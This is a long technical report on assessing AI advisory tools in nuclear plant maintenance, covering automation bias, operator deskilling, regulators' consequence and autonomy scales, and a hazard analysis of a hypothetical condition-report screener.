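A reviewer who checks 50 recommendations a day from a tool that is wrong in 2% of cases will have about one error a day to find. If the tool is wrong in 0.1% of cases, she will have about one error to find every twenty working days. Each check takes as long as before but is much less likely to find an error. Checking less is a sensible response to that experience, so good intentions don't prevent it. Stein calls this learned carelessness, and argues that an aid with 95% accuracy may cause its worst failures only after its users have learned that checking is usually unnecessary.

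A better tool can therefore lead to worse results. What matters for safety is the share of cases that are still wrong after review, which is the tool's error rate multiplied by the share of errors that the reviewers miss. Take two versions of a screener of condition reports, each handling 10,000 reports:

| | Earlier tool | Better tool |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the tool gets wrong | 200 (2%) | 100 (1%) |
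| Errors the reviewers catch (assumed) | 180 (90%) | 20 (20%) |
| Reports still wrong after review | 20 (0.2%) | 80 (0.8%) |

The better tool makes half as many mistakes, but four times as many go uncaught because the catch rate falls from 90% to 20%. These rates are assumptions chosen to show the effect, and nobody has measured them at a plant. The inexperienced radiologists also scored 20% when the suggestions were wrong, but this is a coincidence, and their experiment was too artificial to support the figure.

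The result depends on how much checking declines. If reviewers caught 80% of the better tool's errors, they would leave 0.2% wrong, the same as before. At 85% the plant would be safer than with the earlier tool, and below 80% it would be less safe. An approver who knows only that the new version is twice as accurate can't tell whether it would make the plant safer. This calculation also treats all errors as equally serious, although twenty badly ranked reports about emergency pumps could matter more than eighty about office doors.

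The closest experimental test comes from recruitment. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés and gave a random subset of them algorithmic recommendations. He registered his plan in advance, which guards against picking a flattering result afterwards. According to Big Think, recruiters with the higher-quality AI did worse than those with the lower-quality AI. They spent less time on each résumé and followed the recommendations blindly, while those with the lower-quality AI stayed alert and improved with practice.

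Collins, in *Human-AI collaboration*, asks whether it might sometimes be better for the human to be inattentive. If the software is more accurate than the person, every correction risks making a good answer worse, so an inattentive reviewer does less damage than an attentive one. This objection is fair where the person has nothing to add, but a person in a plant often has information the software lacks, such as that mechanics opened the same valve last week. The recruiters' loss of attention is also more relevant to plant work than the size of their loss in accuracy, because choosing between job applicants has little in common with judging a leak.

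Adding reviewers does not necessarily restore the checking. Stein cites an experiment in which teams were no better than individuals at responding to problems the automation had failed to flag, perhaps because each member assumed someone else had looked. If the supervisor, the screening committee and the managers who review a condition report all start from the same suggested ranking, their checks are no longer independent. Related experiments found that people who felt personally accountable for the result made fewer errors of both kinds, but having to follow a procedure did not protect them in the same way.

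### Bainbridge's argument and the loss of skill

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of what happens to the person in charge of an automated system, in this case in the control rooms of industrial plants. Bainbridge argued that designers tend to see the operator as unreliable and so automate whatever they can. The operator is left with the tasks they couldn't automate, an arbitrary collection with little planned support, including checking that the automatic system works and taking over when it doesn't.

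Taking over manual control requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator who has spent years watching a screen may handle the controls like a beginner, and she will have to use them when something has gone wrong and the job is harder than usual. She will also lack a feel for what the plant is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled a process by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

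Bainbridge also pointed out, from earlier studies of vigilance, that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. An automatic alarm can take over the watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Having operators keep a written log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge called supervising the computer "an impossible task" if the plant installed it because it makes better decisions than the operator, since the operator then has no sound basis for overruling it.

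Bainbridge's argument about knowledge applies to someone reviewing condition reports, though some of her argument concerns emergencies that unfold in seconds and doesn't apply, because a reviewer can stop and read. She held that people learn how a process behaves by making decisions about it and seeing the results, and that they can't learn this in a classroom. The first generation to supervise an automated system relies on skills it acquired before automation. A committee member who spent fifteen years ranking reports by hand can spot a bad ranking from the software, but a successor who has only ever approved rankings may not be able to, and no one will see the difference until the software makes a serious mistake. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training.

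*The ironies of human factors* (2025) applies the same argument to human factors, the discipline that studies how people work with machines. The discipline tends to treat variation in human performance as a liability, although few of its common solutions would work without that variation. One example of useful variation was the engineer at Davis-Besse who began a corrosion checklist for deposits that others had blamed on old leaks, though it wasn't enough on that occasion.

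Direct measurements of lost skill are scarce, and the best ones concern colonoscopy, where software can mark possible growths while a doctor searches the bowel with a camera. In a study that Sánchez reviews, Budzyń and colleagues compared 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without such software, either in the three months before their centre introduced it or in the three months after. The share in which the doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The doctors weren't assigned at random, and a change in the mix of patients could explain part of the drop.

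A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had the software, while they used it and after it was withdrawn. Experienced doctors found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2% of examinations respectively. The rate for inexperienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software and was 36.3% after it was withdrawn. That final rate did not differ significantly from the first after adjusting for differences between patients.

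The two studies conflict less than they seem to. They counted different kinds of growth. The Norwegian result is also uncertain enough to be consistent with a fall to about 23% among the experienced doctors, which would be nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. Those doctors found no more growths with the software than without it, so they may never have come to rely on it. Some loss of skill within months is possible but unproven.

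How this applies to maintenance is uncertain. Finding a growth on a screen is a visual skill that a doctor practises many times a week, while a good screener relies on years of knowledge about one plant. That knowledge may fade more slowly, but it may also be harder to rebuild because the plant would have to find people who still have it.

Staffing changes can make a plant's habit of relying on an advisory tool hard to reverse. Much of this work openly aims to reduce labour and costs. Walker, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstration and Evaluation of Explainable and Trustworthy Predictive Technology for Condition-based Maintenance*, an Idaho National Laboratory report, describe present maintenance programmes as labour-intensive and costly. They want plants to inspect and replace parts when the data indicate a need, not on a fixed schedule. That could well improve maintenance, since taking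 a healthy pump apart can introduce faults. But scheduled inspections also ensure that a person looks at the pump regardless of what the software predicts. Once the plant has dropped those inspections and moved the inspectors to other work, it can't easily go back to deciding without the tool. No study has measured this step at a nuclear plant. It is an inference from the savings that developers promise and the changes a plant would have to make to achieve them.

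The people who approve such changes may mistake a fluent document for their own understanding and discover the gap only when someone asks them to explain it. Bloomfield (2026), in *Understanding*, describes this risk for safety work as "epistemic debt", but does not present it as a measured effect there. The term comes from research on AI-assisted programming, where it describes a team whose systems gain capabilities faster than the team learns how they work.

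### One small change at a time

VIPER, Idaho National Laboratory's program for diagnosing equipment faults, shows how a tool's task can widen. The laboratory developed it with the utility PSEG, using the pumps that supply cooling water to the turbine condensers at two of PSEG's plant sites. The first version of its interface dates from about 2022. By September 2024, Walker and colleagues had added a choice of several diagnostic models, a way to combine the models' answers by vote, and language models that explain the results in words and describe diagrams. In June 2025, Yamani and colleagues suggested adding a chat window through which operators could ask about the current state of the plant.

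Each of these steps has a good reason. Several models that vote are less likely to be wrong than one, and an explanation may help an engineer notice a bad diagnosis. The chat window is so far only a proposal. But together the steps lead from a screen that maintenance engineers use to study one kind of pump to a source of live information for reactor operators. An error on the engineers' screen could delay a repair, while an error in the operators' information could mislead them about what the plant is doing.

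The same thing can happen faster with a screener. It might begin by forwarding condition reports to the right department, and a year later also suggest a priority. The plant might then connect it to the scheduling system, so that accepted priorities fill in the calendar, and later let it close reports that duplicate earlier ones, because everyone finds duplicates a nuisance. Each time, the plant compares the new version with the last one, and the difference is modest. But a tool that began by routing reports can now remove them from consideration. At Davis-Besse, software that closed the repeated entries about the air coolers as duplicates would have removed the repetition that pointed to a leak.

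This kind of growth in tools is documented for both VIPER and the sequence from Diablo Canyon to NIVA, but the conclusion that it makes plants less safe is an inference.

### The case for letting tools grow

The evidence that AI helps people find things is stronger than the evidence that it makes them careless. MASAI, a Swedish trial that Sánchez reviews, randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to standard mammogram screening, in which two radiologists read each image, or to screening with AI support. Screening with AI support detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard screening, and reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. In a separate trial with 685 patients, software raised the share of colonoscopies that found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. The studies that found harm were small or open to other explanations. Sánchez warns that researchers usually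 design trials to detect benefits and seldom to detect harm, which may explain part of this imbalance.

Some nuclear evidence supports the same side. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) describes an experiment with 32 graduate students whose background resembled that of new plant operators. After training, they used software that helped them choose the right procedure for an abnormal event, and made fewer wrong decisions with less mental effort. Students are only a rough guide to licensed crews, and the study offers little evidence about what happens after two years of daily use. Still, condition reports arrive by the hundred, and a tired person reading their eightieth of the day will miss things that software would catch.

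Over-reliance is not inevitable. In *Human Response to an AI-Based Decision Support System* (2022), people played a game in which they chose where to drill on a grid, using recommendations of varying accuracy. They relied on the recommendations about as much as the accuracy warranted. The experimenters had made the flaws in the advice visible. Screening gives worse feedback, because a report ranked too low can wait a year before anyone discovers the error. Tools may even build skill. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (2025), Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues found that doctors who had trained with detection software did better in their later colonoscopies, though the study included only six doctors.

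Nuclear plants also have practices that most hospitals and recruiters lack. Stein, who is worried about automation bias, acknowledges that plants have several layers of review, written reasons for each decision and enough time to think. The shift manager's separate judgement on whether a pump can still do its job is another safeguard, as long as she bases it on the facts and not on the software's ranking. These practices slow the addition of new features, because somebody has to request, justify and sign for each one. They do much less to limit growing trust in the tool, because trust can grow without anyone requesting it. Written reasons also lose their value if the reviewer pastes them in from the tool.

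A wider role is not necessarily a problem. A document search that can read the plant's own procedures may be safer than one that can't, because the mechanic is more likely to find the warning that applies to her valve. Leaving 85 reports unread each day is an improvement if they really are routine and the committee spends the saved time on the other 15.

The MASAI trial of AI-supported breast screening shows what evidence is needed to justify reducing human checking. The trial cut radiologists' reading by almost half, and the researchers then counted the cancers found between screening rounds, which screening may have missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, so the reduced checking had not let more cancers through. The count measured how radiologists and software performed together after the workload changed. Nuclear vendors have given figures for hours saved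 and reports processed, but those figures don't include what their tools and the people using them missed.

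## Defining the tool's task, consequences and authority

The first task of assurance is to record what the tool does, for whom, on what data and with what output, and what happens if the output is wrong, late or missing. Without this record, nobody can tell whether the tool's role has grown.

*What Would Review of an AI Application Look Like?* (Vilim, Munson and Dennis, 2025) describes a trial review of a mock application for software that diagnoses faults in equipment for purifying liquid sodium, a coolant in some advanced reactors. Argonne National Laboratory supplied the application and Sandia National Laboratories the evaluation method. Several of the reviewers' questions were about how the software would be used rather than how accurate it was. They asked how staff would set the threshold for an alert, what would make the software judge a sensor faulty, and how its results would fit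 into normal maintenance procedures. Vilim and colleagues concluded that safety analysis should cover such matters while the tool is still in development, and that the best-performing model might not make the safest system. This was one exercise with no real licence at stake, but the same questions arise for any maintenance tool.

### Writing down the task

The example for the remaining steps of assurance is an invented plant that wants a screener for its condition reports. The figures for the plant and the screener are also invented. The plant receives 12,000 reports a year, or 48 each working day, which is towards the lower end of the 10,000 to 20,000 that the engineering consultancy Jensen Hughes gives for a single plant. Of the 12,000 reports, 120, or 1%, are serious, meaning that they describe a fault that could stop safety-related equipment from doing its job.

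"Screens condition reports" is too broad a description of the task, because screening involves several decisions. EPRI lists the ranking of reports separately from three others: whether equipment has lost a function that the plant must track under federal maintenance rules, which trend code the report gets, and whether the plant has to notify the regulator. A wrong decision about notification could put the plant in breach of its licence within days, whereas a wrong trend code distorts the following year's statistics.

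Idaho National Laboratory has divided the whole work management process into single decisions and actions, listing the staff who perform each one and an estimate of the time it takes. It did this to find where automation would save the most work. A plant can use the same breakdown for assurance if it also records what a mistake in each decision could cause. The entry for the screener might read "suggest to the screening committee whether a new report is significant, an ordinary condition adverse to quality, or minor".

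The data must be defined just as precisely. The utility Exelon's slides from an NRC workshop list the fields of a condition report, including the site, the unit, the affected system, a subject line, a description, and the actions the worker took and recommends. Old reports also contain entries that people added later, such as the cause of the fault. A screener that learned from these would do well on old reports but worse on new ones, which lack those entries. EPRI therefore makes identifying the data known at the time of the decision a separate step. The record should also list information the tool never receives, such as the operator's phone call to the shift manager.

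The screener might classify a serious report as minor, or a server fault on Friday evening might delay its output until Monday. It might also return nothing for a report with an unusual format. If the surrounding software shows the committee only reports that have a category, the committee won't see that one. The plant can avoid this by setting a rule in advance that any report without an output goes straight to a person.

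### Consequence and autonomy

How much evidence a tool needs depends mainly on how much harm its failure could do and how much it does without a person's decision. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, a joint paper by the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC), uses these two scales. They released it on 5 September 2024, after an informal collaboration on new technologies that began in March 2022, according to the CNSC's *Trilateral Principles Paper on the Deployment of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Activities*. The paper sets out principles but is not a requirement or official guidance in any of the three countries, and each regulator can refuse a use of AI that another has accepted.

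The regulators divide each scale in two, which gives four regions:

| | A person decides, with help from AI | AI decides, under supervision or alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Failure has little or no effect on safety or security** | Region 1 | Region 2 |
| **Failure could significantly affect safety or security** | Region 3, such as tools that help design or maintain safety systems | Region 4, such as AI that optimises control and protection |

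Region 1 allows the most flexibility. In region 3 a person can check the output before anyone acts on it, but an unnoticed error could do serious harm, so the three regulators call for a robust check of every output. They also warn that one tool installed at several reactors could fail in the same way at all of them. In region 4 a person may not be able to check the output in a reasonable time, so either the AI has to work properly or something more dependable has to contain its failures.

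The chart has no numbers, and the regulators don't claim that it measures risk. It is meant to make a plant judge consequence and autonomy separately. Otherwise, it is easy to count the human check twice. A vendor may argue that the screener's errors have small consequences because the committee will catch them, and then that the screener has little autonomy because the committee decides. The committee should count only in the judgement of autonomy, because the consequence scale covers what happens if an error gets through.

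### The NRC's autonomy levels

The NRC's 2023 *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan*, which covers fiscal years 2023 to 2027, includes a finer scale of autonomy. The NRC calls the levels "notional".

| Level | What the AI does | Hypothetical maintenance example |
|---|---|---|
| 0: AI not used | Nothing | A mechanic changes a pump's oil every six months. |
| 1: Insight | Helps with optimisation, guidance or business processes, with no effect on plant safety, security or control | Software forecasts the repair hours that the office building will need next year. |
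| 2: Collaboration | Makes recommendations that could affect safety, security or control, which a person vets and carries out | Software suggests that an emergency pump has a worn seal, and an engineer decides what to inspect. |
| 3: Operation | Makes decisions that could affect them and acts, with human oversight | Software moves the date of the pump's next inspection, and a scheduler can move it back. |
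| 4: Fully autonomous | Operates, controls and adapts without relying on a person | Software finds that a cooling valve responds slowly and changes its control settings. |

The NRC's levels combine autonomy with consequence. Level 1 covers only uses that would not affect safety, while levels 2 to 4 cover uses that could. A tool that orders office chairs with no human involvement therefore fits no level well, because it is too autonomous for level 1 and too harmless for level 4. In maintenance, the more common problem is a tool that has little autonomy but could affect safety. For example, a vendor may put a tool that provides information about an emergency pump at level 1 because it does nothing more. By the NRC's wording, such a tool belongs at level 2 or higher.

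NRC staff seem to have seen the difficulty. *AI Characteristics for Regulatory Consideration* (Dennis, 2023) presents the levels as a starting point for discussion and lists safety significance and autonomy as separate characteristics, along with six others such as security and how often the model changes. A plant can also keep safety significance and autonomy separate by using the joint paper's scale for consequence and the NRC's levels only for who decides.

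The levels are in the 2023 document, not in the newer plan, Flanders's *FY26 Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan*, which covers the agency's own use of AI. According to the NRC's *Super Intelligence* page, the NRC began replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its communications after an executive order of 29 September 2026. Both terms refer to the same technology.

### When "advisory" is only a label

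A task description that calls a tool "advisory" becomes wrong if reviewers come to check the tool's output less than the plant intended. The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC recommend that whenever a plant gives a function to a machine, it consider the supervising work left to people. If nobody has time for that work, the tool has more authority than "advisory" implies.

Asking the people on shift and checking the software's logs are better ways to find out how much authority a tool has than reading the procedure.

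- What happens if nobody responds to the output? If it takes effect anyway, the tool decides and people have a veto.
- How long do reviewers have? A committee that confirms 48 categories in a half-hour meeting has about 37 seconds for each, and less once it stops to discuss one.
- What does disagreeing cost in extra clicks, written reasons or signatures?
- Do reviewers see the original report, or only the tool's summary? Nobody can find a missing detail in a summary that leaves it out.
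- How often do reviewers change the output, and how often should they have? If they change 1%, the tool may be nearly always right, or they may have stopped reading. The rate alone doesn't distinguish the two.
- Which other people and programs use the output, and do they know that software produced it?
- Could the plant do the work by hand next week if the tool stopped?

The answers may differ between a plant's two units, or between the day and night shifts. A cautious approver would base her decision on the least careful use she finds, because errors are most likely to go undetected there.

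### Three versions of the screener

The hypothetical screener comes in three versions. Version 1 suggests a category for each report, and the committee reads the report and enters its own decision. Version 2 sets the report's priority, which takes effect at the end of the next working day unless someone objects. Version 3 does the same but also closes reports it scores as minor with high confidence. Suppose it closes 60% of all reports, or 7,200 a year.

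Version 3 is plausible. Mandelli and Wang reported that plants were starting to use text software, mainly to filter out reports unrelated to safety. A patent, *Automated screening, remediation, and disposition of issues in energy facilities*, describes systems that screen, remedy or dispose of entries in corrective action programmes and attach a confidence value to each assessment. The patent shows that somebody wanted to protect the idea, but not that any plant uses it.

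| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it does | Suggests a category | Sets the priority unless someone objects | Sets priorities and closes minor reports |
| If no person acts | The report waits for the committee | The priority takes effect | The report closes, or its priority takes effect |
| Who reads the report | The committee | Anyone who chooses to open it | For 7,200 reports a year, possibly nobody |
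| If the tool returns nothing | The committee decides without a suggestion | The report may end up last in the queue | The report stays open but may end up last in the queue |
| Consequence of failure | High | High | High |
| NRC level | 2 | 3 | 4 for the closed reports, 3 for the rest |
| Region in the joint paper | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The consequence is high in all three versions because each of them handles reports about safety-related equipment. This includes version 3, which closes only the reports it classifies as minor, because it can wrongly classify a serious report as minor and close it. If that happens to one in a thousand of the reports it closes, the plant loses about seven serious reports a year out of 120. The shift manager will still hear about some of them by phone, especially where equipment has plainly stopped working, but she is less likely to get a call about a stain that has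 grown since the last outage.

Version 2 is the hardest to place. It belongs in region 4 if the test is who decides, because the priority takes effect without a person's decision. If the test is whether people have time to check the output before anyone acts on it, it belongs in region 3, because they have a day. The three regulators use both tests, which give the same result for most control systems. Region 4 is the safer choice here, because people may not use the day to check the output. A plant could argue for region 3 by requiring a named person to open each report and confirm its priority, but that would make version 2 close to version 1.

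Version 3 fits the heading of the NRC's level 4, "machine decision-making with no human intervention", better than the full description, which refers to operation and control, because a screener doesn't control anything. If staff read a sample of 50 closed reports a month, the plant could claim level 3 because people would then supervise the tool, but they would still leave 6,600 of the year's 7,200 closed reports unread.

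Version 3 is more than ordinary automation, though a vendor might argue otherwise. The NRC distinguishes automation, which follows rules that people wrote in advance, from autonomy, where training determines when the system acts and what it does. People wrote the rule "Close every report that scores above 0.95 as minor", but a trained model produces the score. Training therefore determines which reports the rule applies to, and a plant cannot tell which ones will be closed by reading the rule alone.

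The change from version 1 to version 2 should trigger a new assessment, even if the model is identical and the vendor presents the change as a setting. In version 1 a neglected report stays in the backlog, where people can see that nobody has dealt with it, but in version 2 it gets a decision that looks like any other. The change to version 3 needs another assessment because closing a report removes it from the queue, where an engineer might have come across it even at a low priority.

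Version 1 can also become version 2 without a software change if the committee starts approving the whole list at once. The plant should treat this as it would a software change and reassess the tool. To help detect the shift, the task description needs a measurable sign, such as the share of reports that committee members open before approving them.

Moving a tool to a new setting can change its position too. The three regulators give the example of software that checks camera images for fire in an auxiliary building with no safety role. Plant staff might want to use it in a room with safety-related equipment. The software would do the same task with the same autonomy, but a missed fire would matter far more, and the lighting and equipment might differ from anything in its training data.

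Reassessing after every change would be expensive and could discourage a plant from installing improvements. It is reasonable to reassess only when a change alters an entry in the task description: the decision, the data, the users, what happens if nobody acts, or the worst result of an error. A clearer screen layout would normally go through the plant's ordinary software controls. But if the new layout hides the original report behind an extra click, it changes what reviewers see and should prompt a reassessment.

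### A search tool that omits a document

Suppose a mechanic asks a search tool how to repack the gland on an emergency pump's valve. The tool quotes three passages from the manual accurately but misses a later bulletin that withdrew the packing material the manual recommends. She uses the withdrawn material, the valve passes its test, and the packing fails some months later.

A search tool determines what the mechanic reads before she decides how to repack the gland, although such tools seem to belong in region 1 because they only provide information. The three regulators suggest classifying a tool by asking whether it can introduce a fault, whether it can miss an existing one, and whether people can verify its output by other means. For a search tool, omissions are hard to verify. The mechanic can check a false statement by opening the cited page, but an omitted bulletin has no citation,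 so she would have to search again by another route, which is the work the tool was bought to save her.

Keyword searches and experienced colleagues also miss documents, and a good search tool may miss fewer. That is a strong argument for using one, and a fair test would compare it with those methods. But if mechanics stop trying other search terms or asking colleagues, each missed document may do more harm to the plant, even though there are fewer of them.

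The consequence of an error also depends on what the user is searching for. A clerk looking for a travel form and a mechanic working on an emergency pump may use the same search box. The plant can assess the tool for the most serious use it allows, or it can limit the uses. For example, the planner can attach every current bulletin to the work package from a controlled list for the equipment, so that the search provides only background. If the search then omits a bulletin, the mechanic is inconvenienced but still has the warning in the package. This works as long as mechanics read the package, and they may stop reading it if the search is quicker.

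### Harmless tools with serious effects

The joint paper gives an example of a tool whose consequences are easy to underrate. A plant uses AI to analyse maintenance data from its turbine, which generates electricity and has no direct role in reactor safety, and to decide which maintenance tasks to reduce. With less maintenance, the turbine may have more unnecessary automatic shutdowns, or trips. These can cause the reactor to trip, and each reactor trip requires the safety systems to operate.

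The safety systems are as reliable as before, but the plant needs them more often. If they fail once in every 10,000 demands, a plant with one trip a year can expect 0.0001 failures a year. If the reduced maintenance leads to three trips a year, it can expect three times as many. Someone who assessed the tool by looking only at the turbine would find lower costs and a few lost days of generation, but would miss this added risk.

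Tools can also pass errors to one another. Suppose the screener labels reports of dripping valves as housekeeping. A second program counts valve faults from those labels, finds few, and recommends inspecting the valves every four years instead of every two. The engineer who approves the longer interval sees the low count but not the reports. Each tool has a modest task and a person who signs for it, but the engineer is relying on labels she has no reason to doubt.

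The task description should therefore name everything that uses the tool's output, and the tool should be rated by the most serious consequence among those uses. Without a limit, this rule would put almost every program in a plant in the high-consequence half of the chart, because most records eventually feed into some safety decision. A workable limit is to stop tracing uses at the first check that would find the error without relying on the tool's output. For a pump that won't start, that check is the monthly test, which runs regardless of how the screener ranked the pump's reports. The test would not find boric acid slowly corroding a steel lid, so the screener keeps its high rating for corrosion.

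## Finding the hazards and limiting what the tool can do

Once a plant has defined a tool's task, it has to work out how a wrong output could lead to harm, and then limit what the tool can do. Some errors are easy to overlook. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which gives guidance on using AI in operational technology, meaning the computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment. Its fictional assessment of software that predicts when an industrial generator will fail lists only the risk that staff might replace equipment too early. It omits the opposite error, which is more dangerous for a nuclear plant's emergency generator, where the software misses a failing generator and nobody repairs it.

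### A method for tracing harm

Engineers often use failure modes and effects analysis, in which they list each part of a system, the ways it can fail and the effects of each failure. This works well for a pump. A screener can do harm without any part of it breaking, for example by delivering a correct priority too late. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and colleagues developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, covers such cases too. It has four steps:

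1. Name the losses to prevent, and the hazards, meaning the conditions that could lead to them.
2. Draw who or what controls each part of the system, and what information each controller gets back.
3. For each action a controller takes, ask whether it could be unsafe if it were missing, wrong, badly timed or kept in force too long.
4. Work out what could cause each unsafe action, and set constraints to prevent it.

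For the hypothetical plant, the loss is a release of radioactive material. The hazard is that safety-related equipment can't do its job, or is losing the ability to, and the people responsible for it don't know. In the drawing, managers direct mechanics, mechanics work on the equipment, and managers learn its condition from condition reports. The screener is on the path those reports take back to managers. If a report of a leak doesn't reach them, they can't order a repair, so the screener can contribute to the hazard even though it doesn't act on the equipment directly.

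Suppose the plant analyses version 2 of the screener, which sets priorities that take effect unless someone objects. The vendor also offers two options, merging duplicate reports and assigning trend codes, which are labels the plant uses to count similar faults. The third step of STPA then gives this table:

| Action | Missing | Wrong | Badly timed | Kept too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set a priority | An oddly formatted report drops off the list | A serious report gets a minor priority | The priority arrives after the weekend | The priority stays low although the leak has grown |
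| Merge duplicates | Fifty reports of one leak bury the others | Reports about two pumps become one | The merger happens before an engineer reads the second report | Later leaks keep joining a report about an old one |
| Assign a trend code | The report is missing from the count | Similar leaks get different codes | The code arrives after the quarterly review | Old codes remain after an update changes how the tool codes |

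The table gives no likelihoods. The fourth step takes each entry and follows it to the equipment.

### Four failures of the screener

A worker writes "stain under valve on emergency pump line, bigger than last outage". The screener learned from old reports in which "stain" usually meant a cleaning job, so it ranks this one as minor. Nobody objects by the end of the next day. A crew wipes away the stain, which was evidence of a leak, and closes the report without fixing the leak.

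If the screener wrongly gives a report minor priority, the danger depends on how soon another check would find the fault. On average, an inspection every 18 months would take 18 times as long to find it as a monthly test. This suggests barring the screener from giving minor priority to a report about safety-related equipment whose next independent check is more than, say, a month away. Ordinary software can look up the date of that check in the maintenance schedule.

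The second failure involves two emergency pumps that back each other up. The plant already has a report of a dripping gland on pump A when another worker describes the same problem on pump B in almost the same words. The screener merges the two reports. Mechanics repack the gland on pump A, the plant closes the merged report, and pump B keeps leaking. If one bad batch of packing caused both leaks, the plant also misses the sign that a single fault threatens two pumps it counts as independent. The screener should merge reports only when they have the same equipment number, and it should do so by linking them and keeping both. Workers sometimes leave the number out, and those reports should stay separate. The screener should also show how often a fault has come back, since repetition was a warning at Davis-Besse.

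A trend can disappear even when no single output is clearly wrong. Suppose the plant investigates whenever five reports in a quarter have the same trend code. Workers report eight dripping valves from one manufacturer, and the screener codes three as packing leaks, three as housekeeping and two as boric acid deposits. A reviewer could defend each code, but no code reaches five, so the trend doesn't trigger an investigation. Language models can make this worse because, as CISA notes, engineers usually build in some randomness, so the same report may get different codes on different days. The plant can reduce the randomness if the product allows it, and count faults by equipment type and manufacturer as well as by code. After each update to the tool, the plant can also rerun a fixed set of old reports. Otherwise it can't tell whether a drop in reported packing leaks comes from better valves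 or from a new model.

Finally, the tool may stop working when the plant needs it most. During refuelling, the plant might receive 150 reports a day instead of 48, but the committee can screen only 60 by hand. If the tool fails for the last three days of refuelling, 270 reports are left waiting. About three of these would be serious at the usual rate of 1%, and the plant may restart the reactor before anyone has read them. If the tool stays off after refuelling, the committee can clear only 12 reports from the backlog each day on top of the new ones, and needs more than four weeks to catch up.

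Heavy use can also cause the failure. Many language models run as paid services with usage limits, and a surge of reports uses up the allowance sooner. ExecutiveGov's *CISA, Allies Issue AI Token Consumption Guidance* reports a warning from the cyber agencies of five countries that attackers can exhaust an organisation's allowance to lock out its staff. The agencies recommend spreading work across several providers, and they advise operators of critical infrastructure to keep a manual fallback ready.

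### Invented sources and faults learned as normal

A screener mostly makes classification errors. A language model that answers questions can also invent a source, or cite a real procedure for something it doesn't contain. Ordinary software can catch some of these errors by checking that the document exists and that any quoted words appear in it.

Misreading is harder to catch. Suppose a procedure lets mechanics keep a valve shut for 72 hours provided the second emergency pump is available. The tool's summary cites the right procedure and the right number of hours but omits the condition. A planner who relies on it might schedule work on the second pump for the same day and leave the plant with neither pump. Showing the original passage beside the summary helps if the planner reads it, but not if the search missed the relevant document.

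CISA and its partners conclude that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions for operational technology. The committee still makes the decision in version 1 of the screener, but in version 2 a low priority takes effect without anyone reading it. This is arguably a safety decision whenever the report concerns an emergency pump. If so, a plant should not build version 2 on a language model.

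Anomaly detectors can learn to treat a fault as normal. If a pump bearing that should run at 61 °C was already worn during the training period and ran at 68 °C, the detector will predict 68 °C and raise no alert. Retraining can gradually produce the same result. Suppose the bearing warms by one degree a month, the alert limit is five degrees, and the software retrains every month on the previous month's readings. The reading is never much more than a degree above the prediction, so the detector raises no alert, even though the bearing is 12 degrees hotter after a year.

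The nine agencies recommend continuously refining models with new operating data, which could cause this problem. They also recommend the remedy, which is to keep a record of a known good state. The plant can keep a copy of the model trained just after an overhaul, when mechanics had measured the bearing, and compare newer versions with it. The plant should also keep the ordinary fixed-temperature alarm, because it doesn't depend on what the software has learned.

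### One model at many plants

Suppose a new kind of leak appears, and the screening committee at each of 40 plants independently has a 5% chance of ranking it too low. On average, two plants miss it, and the other 38 can warn them by reporting it to the industry. Now suppose all 40 committees follow the rankings of the same AI screener, which also has a 5% chance of ranking this kind of leak too low. The average is still two misses, but now either every plant notices the leak or none does. There is a 5% chance that none does, and then no plant writes an event report to warn the others.

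*GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) cites operating experience with digital control systems, where faults common to every identical copy are the main concern of this kind. The established defence is to use different designs. This may be harder than it looks for AI tools, because two vendors can build their products on the same language model and pass on the same blind spots. A plant that wants independent tools therefore has to ask vendors which model each one uses.

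Sharing a model also lets one correction reach every plant, but a bad update can spread just as fast. The fleet's operator could install updates at a few plants first and wait some weeks before installing them at the rest.

### What each design limit prevents

The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC point out that no method exists to quantify the probability that an AI component will fail. They suggest that confidence may have to come from the system around the component. They also recommend using the simplest technology that will do the job, which may not be AI. For instance, a few lines of ordinary code would find many duplicate reports by matching equipment numbers and dates.

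**Read-only access** means that the tool can read plant data but can't change records or equipment settings. Version 1 of the screener can have read-only access if it writes its suggestions to a separate list. Versions 2 and 3 can't, because they have to change priorities and close reports. Read-only access also prevents a vendor or manager from turning version 1 into version 2 by changing a setting, but it doesn't prevent the committee from approving the whole list without reading it.

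**One-way data links** let data out of the plant's protected networks and let nothing back in, so an attacker who takes over an AI tool on the business network can't use the link to reach the equipment. NRC guidance allows only outbound communication from the two most protected levels of a plant's systems, according to *Experimental Assessment of a Multi-Class AI/ML Architecture for Real-Time Characterization* (Dahm, Vasili and colleagues, 2025). Among the past incidents the paper lists, a computer worm made a safety display at Davis-Besse inaccessible for five hours in 2003, and a maintenance update led to a reactor shutdown at the Hatch plant in Georgia in 2008, with no attacker involved.

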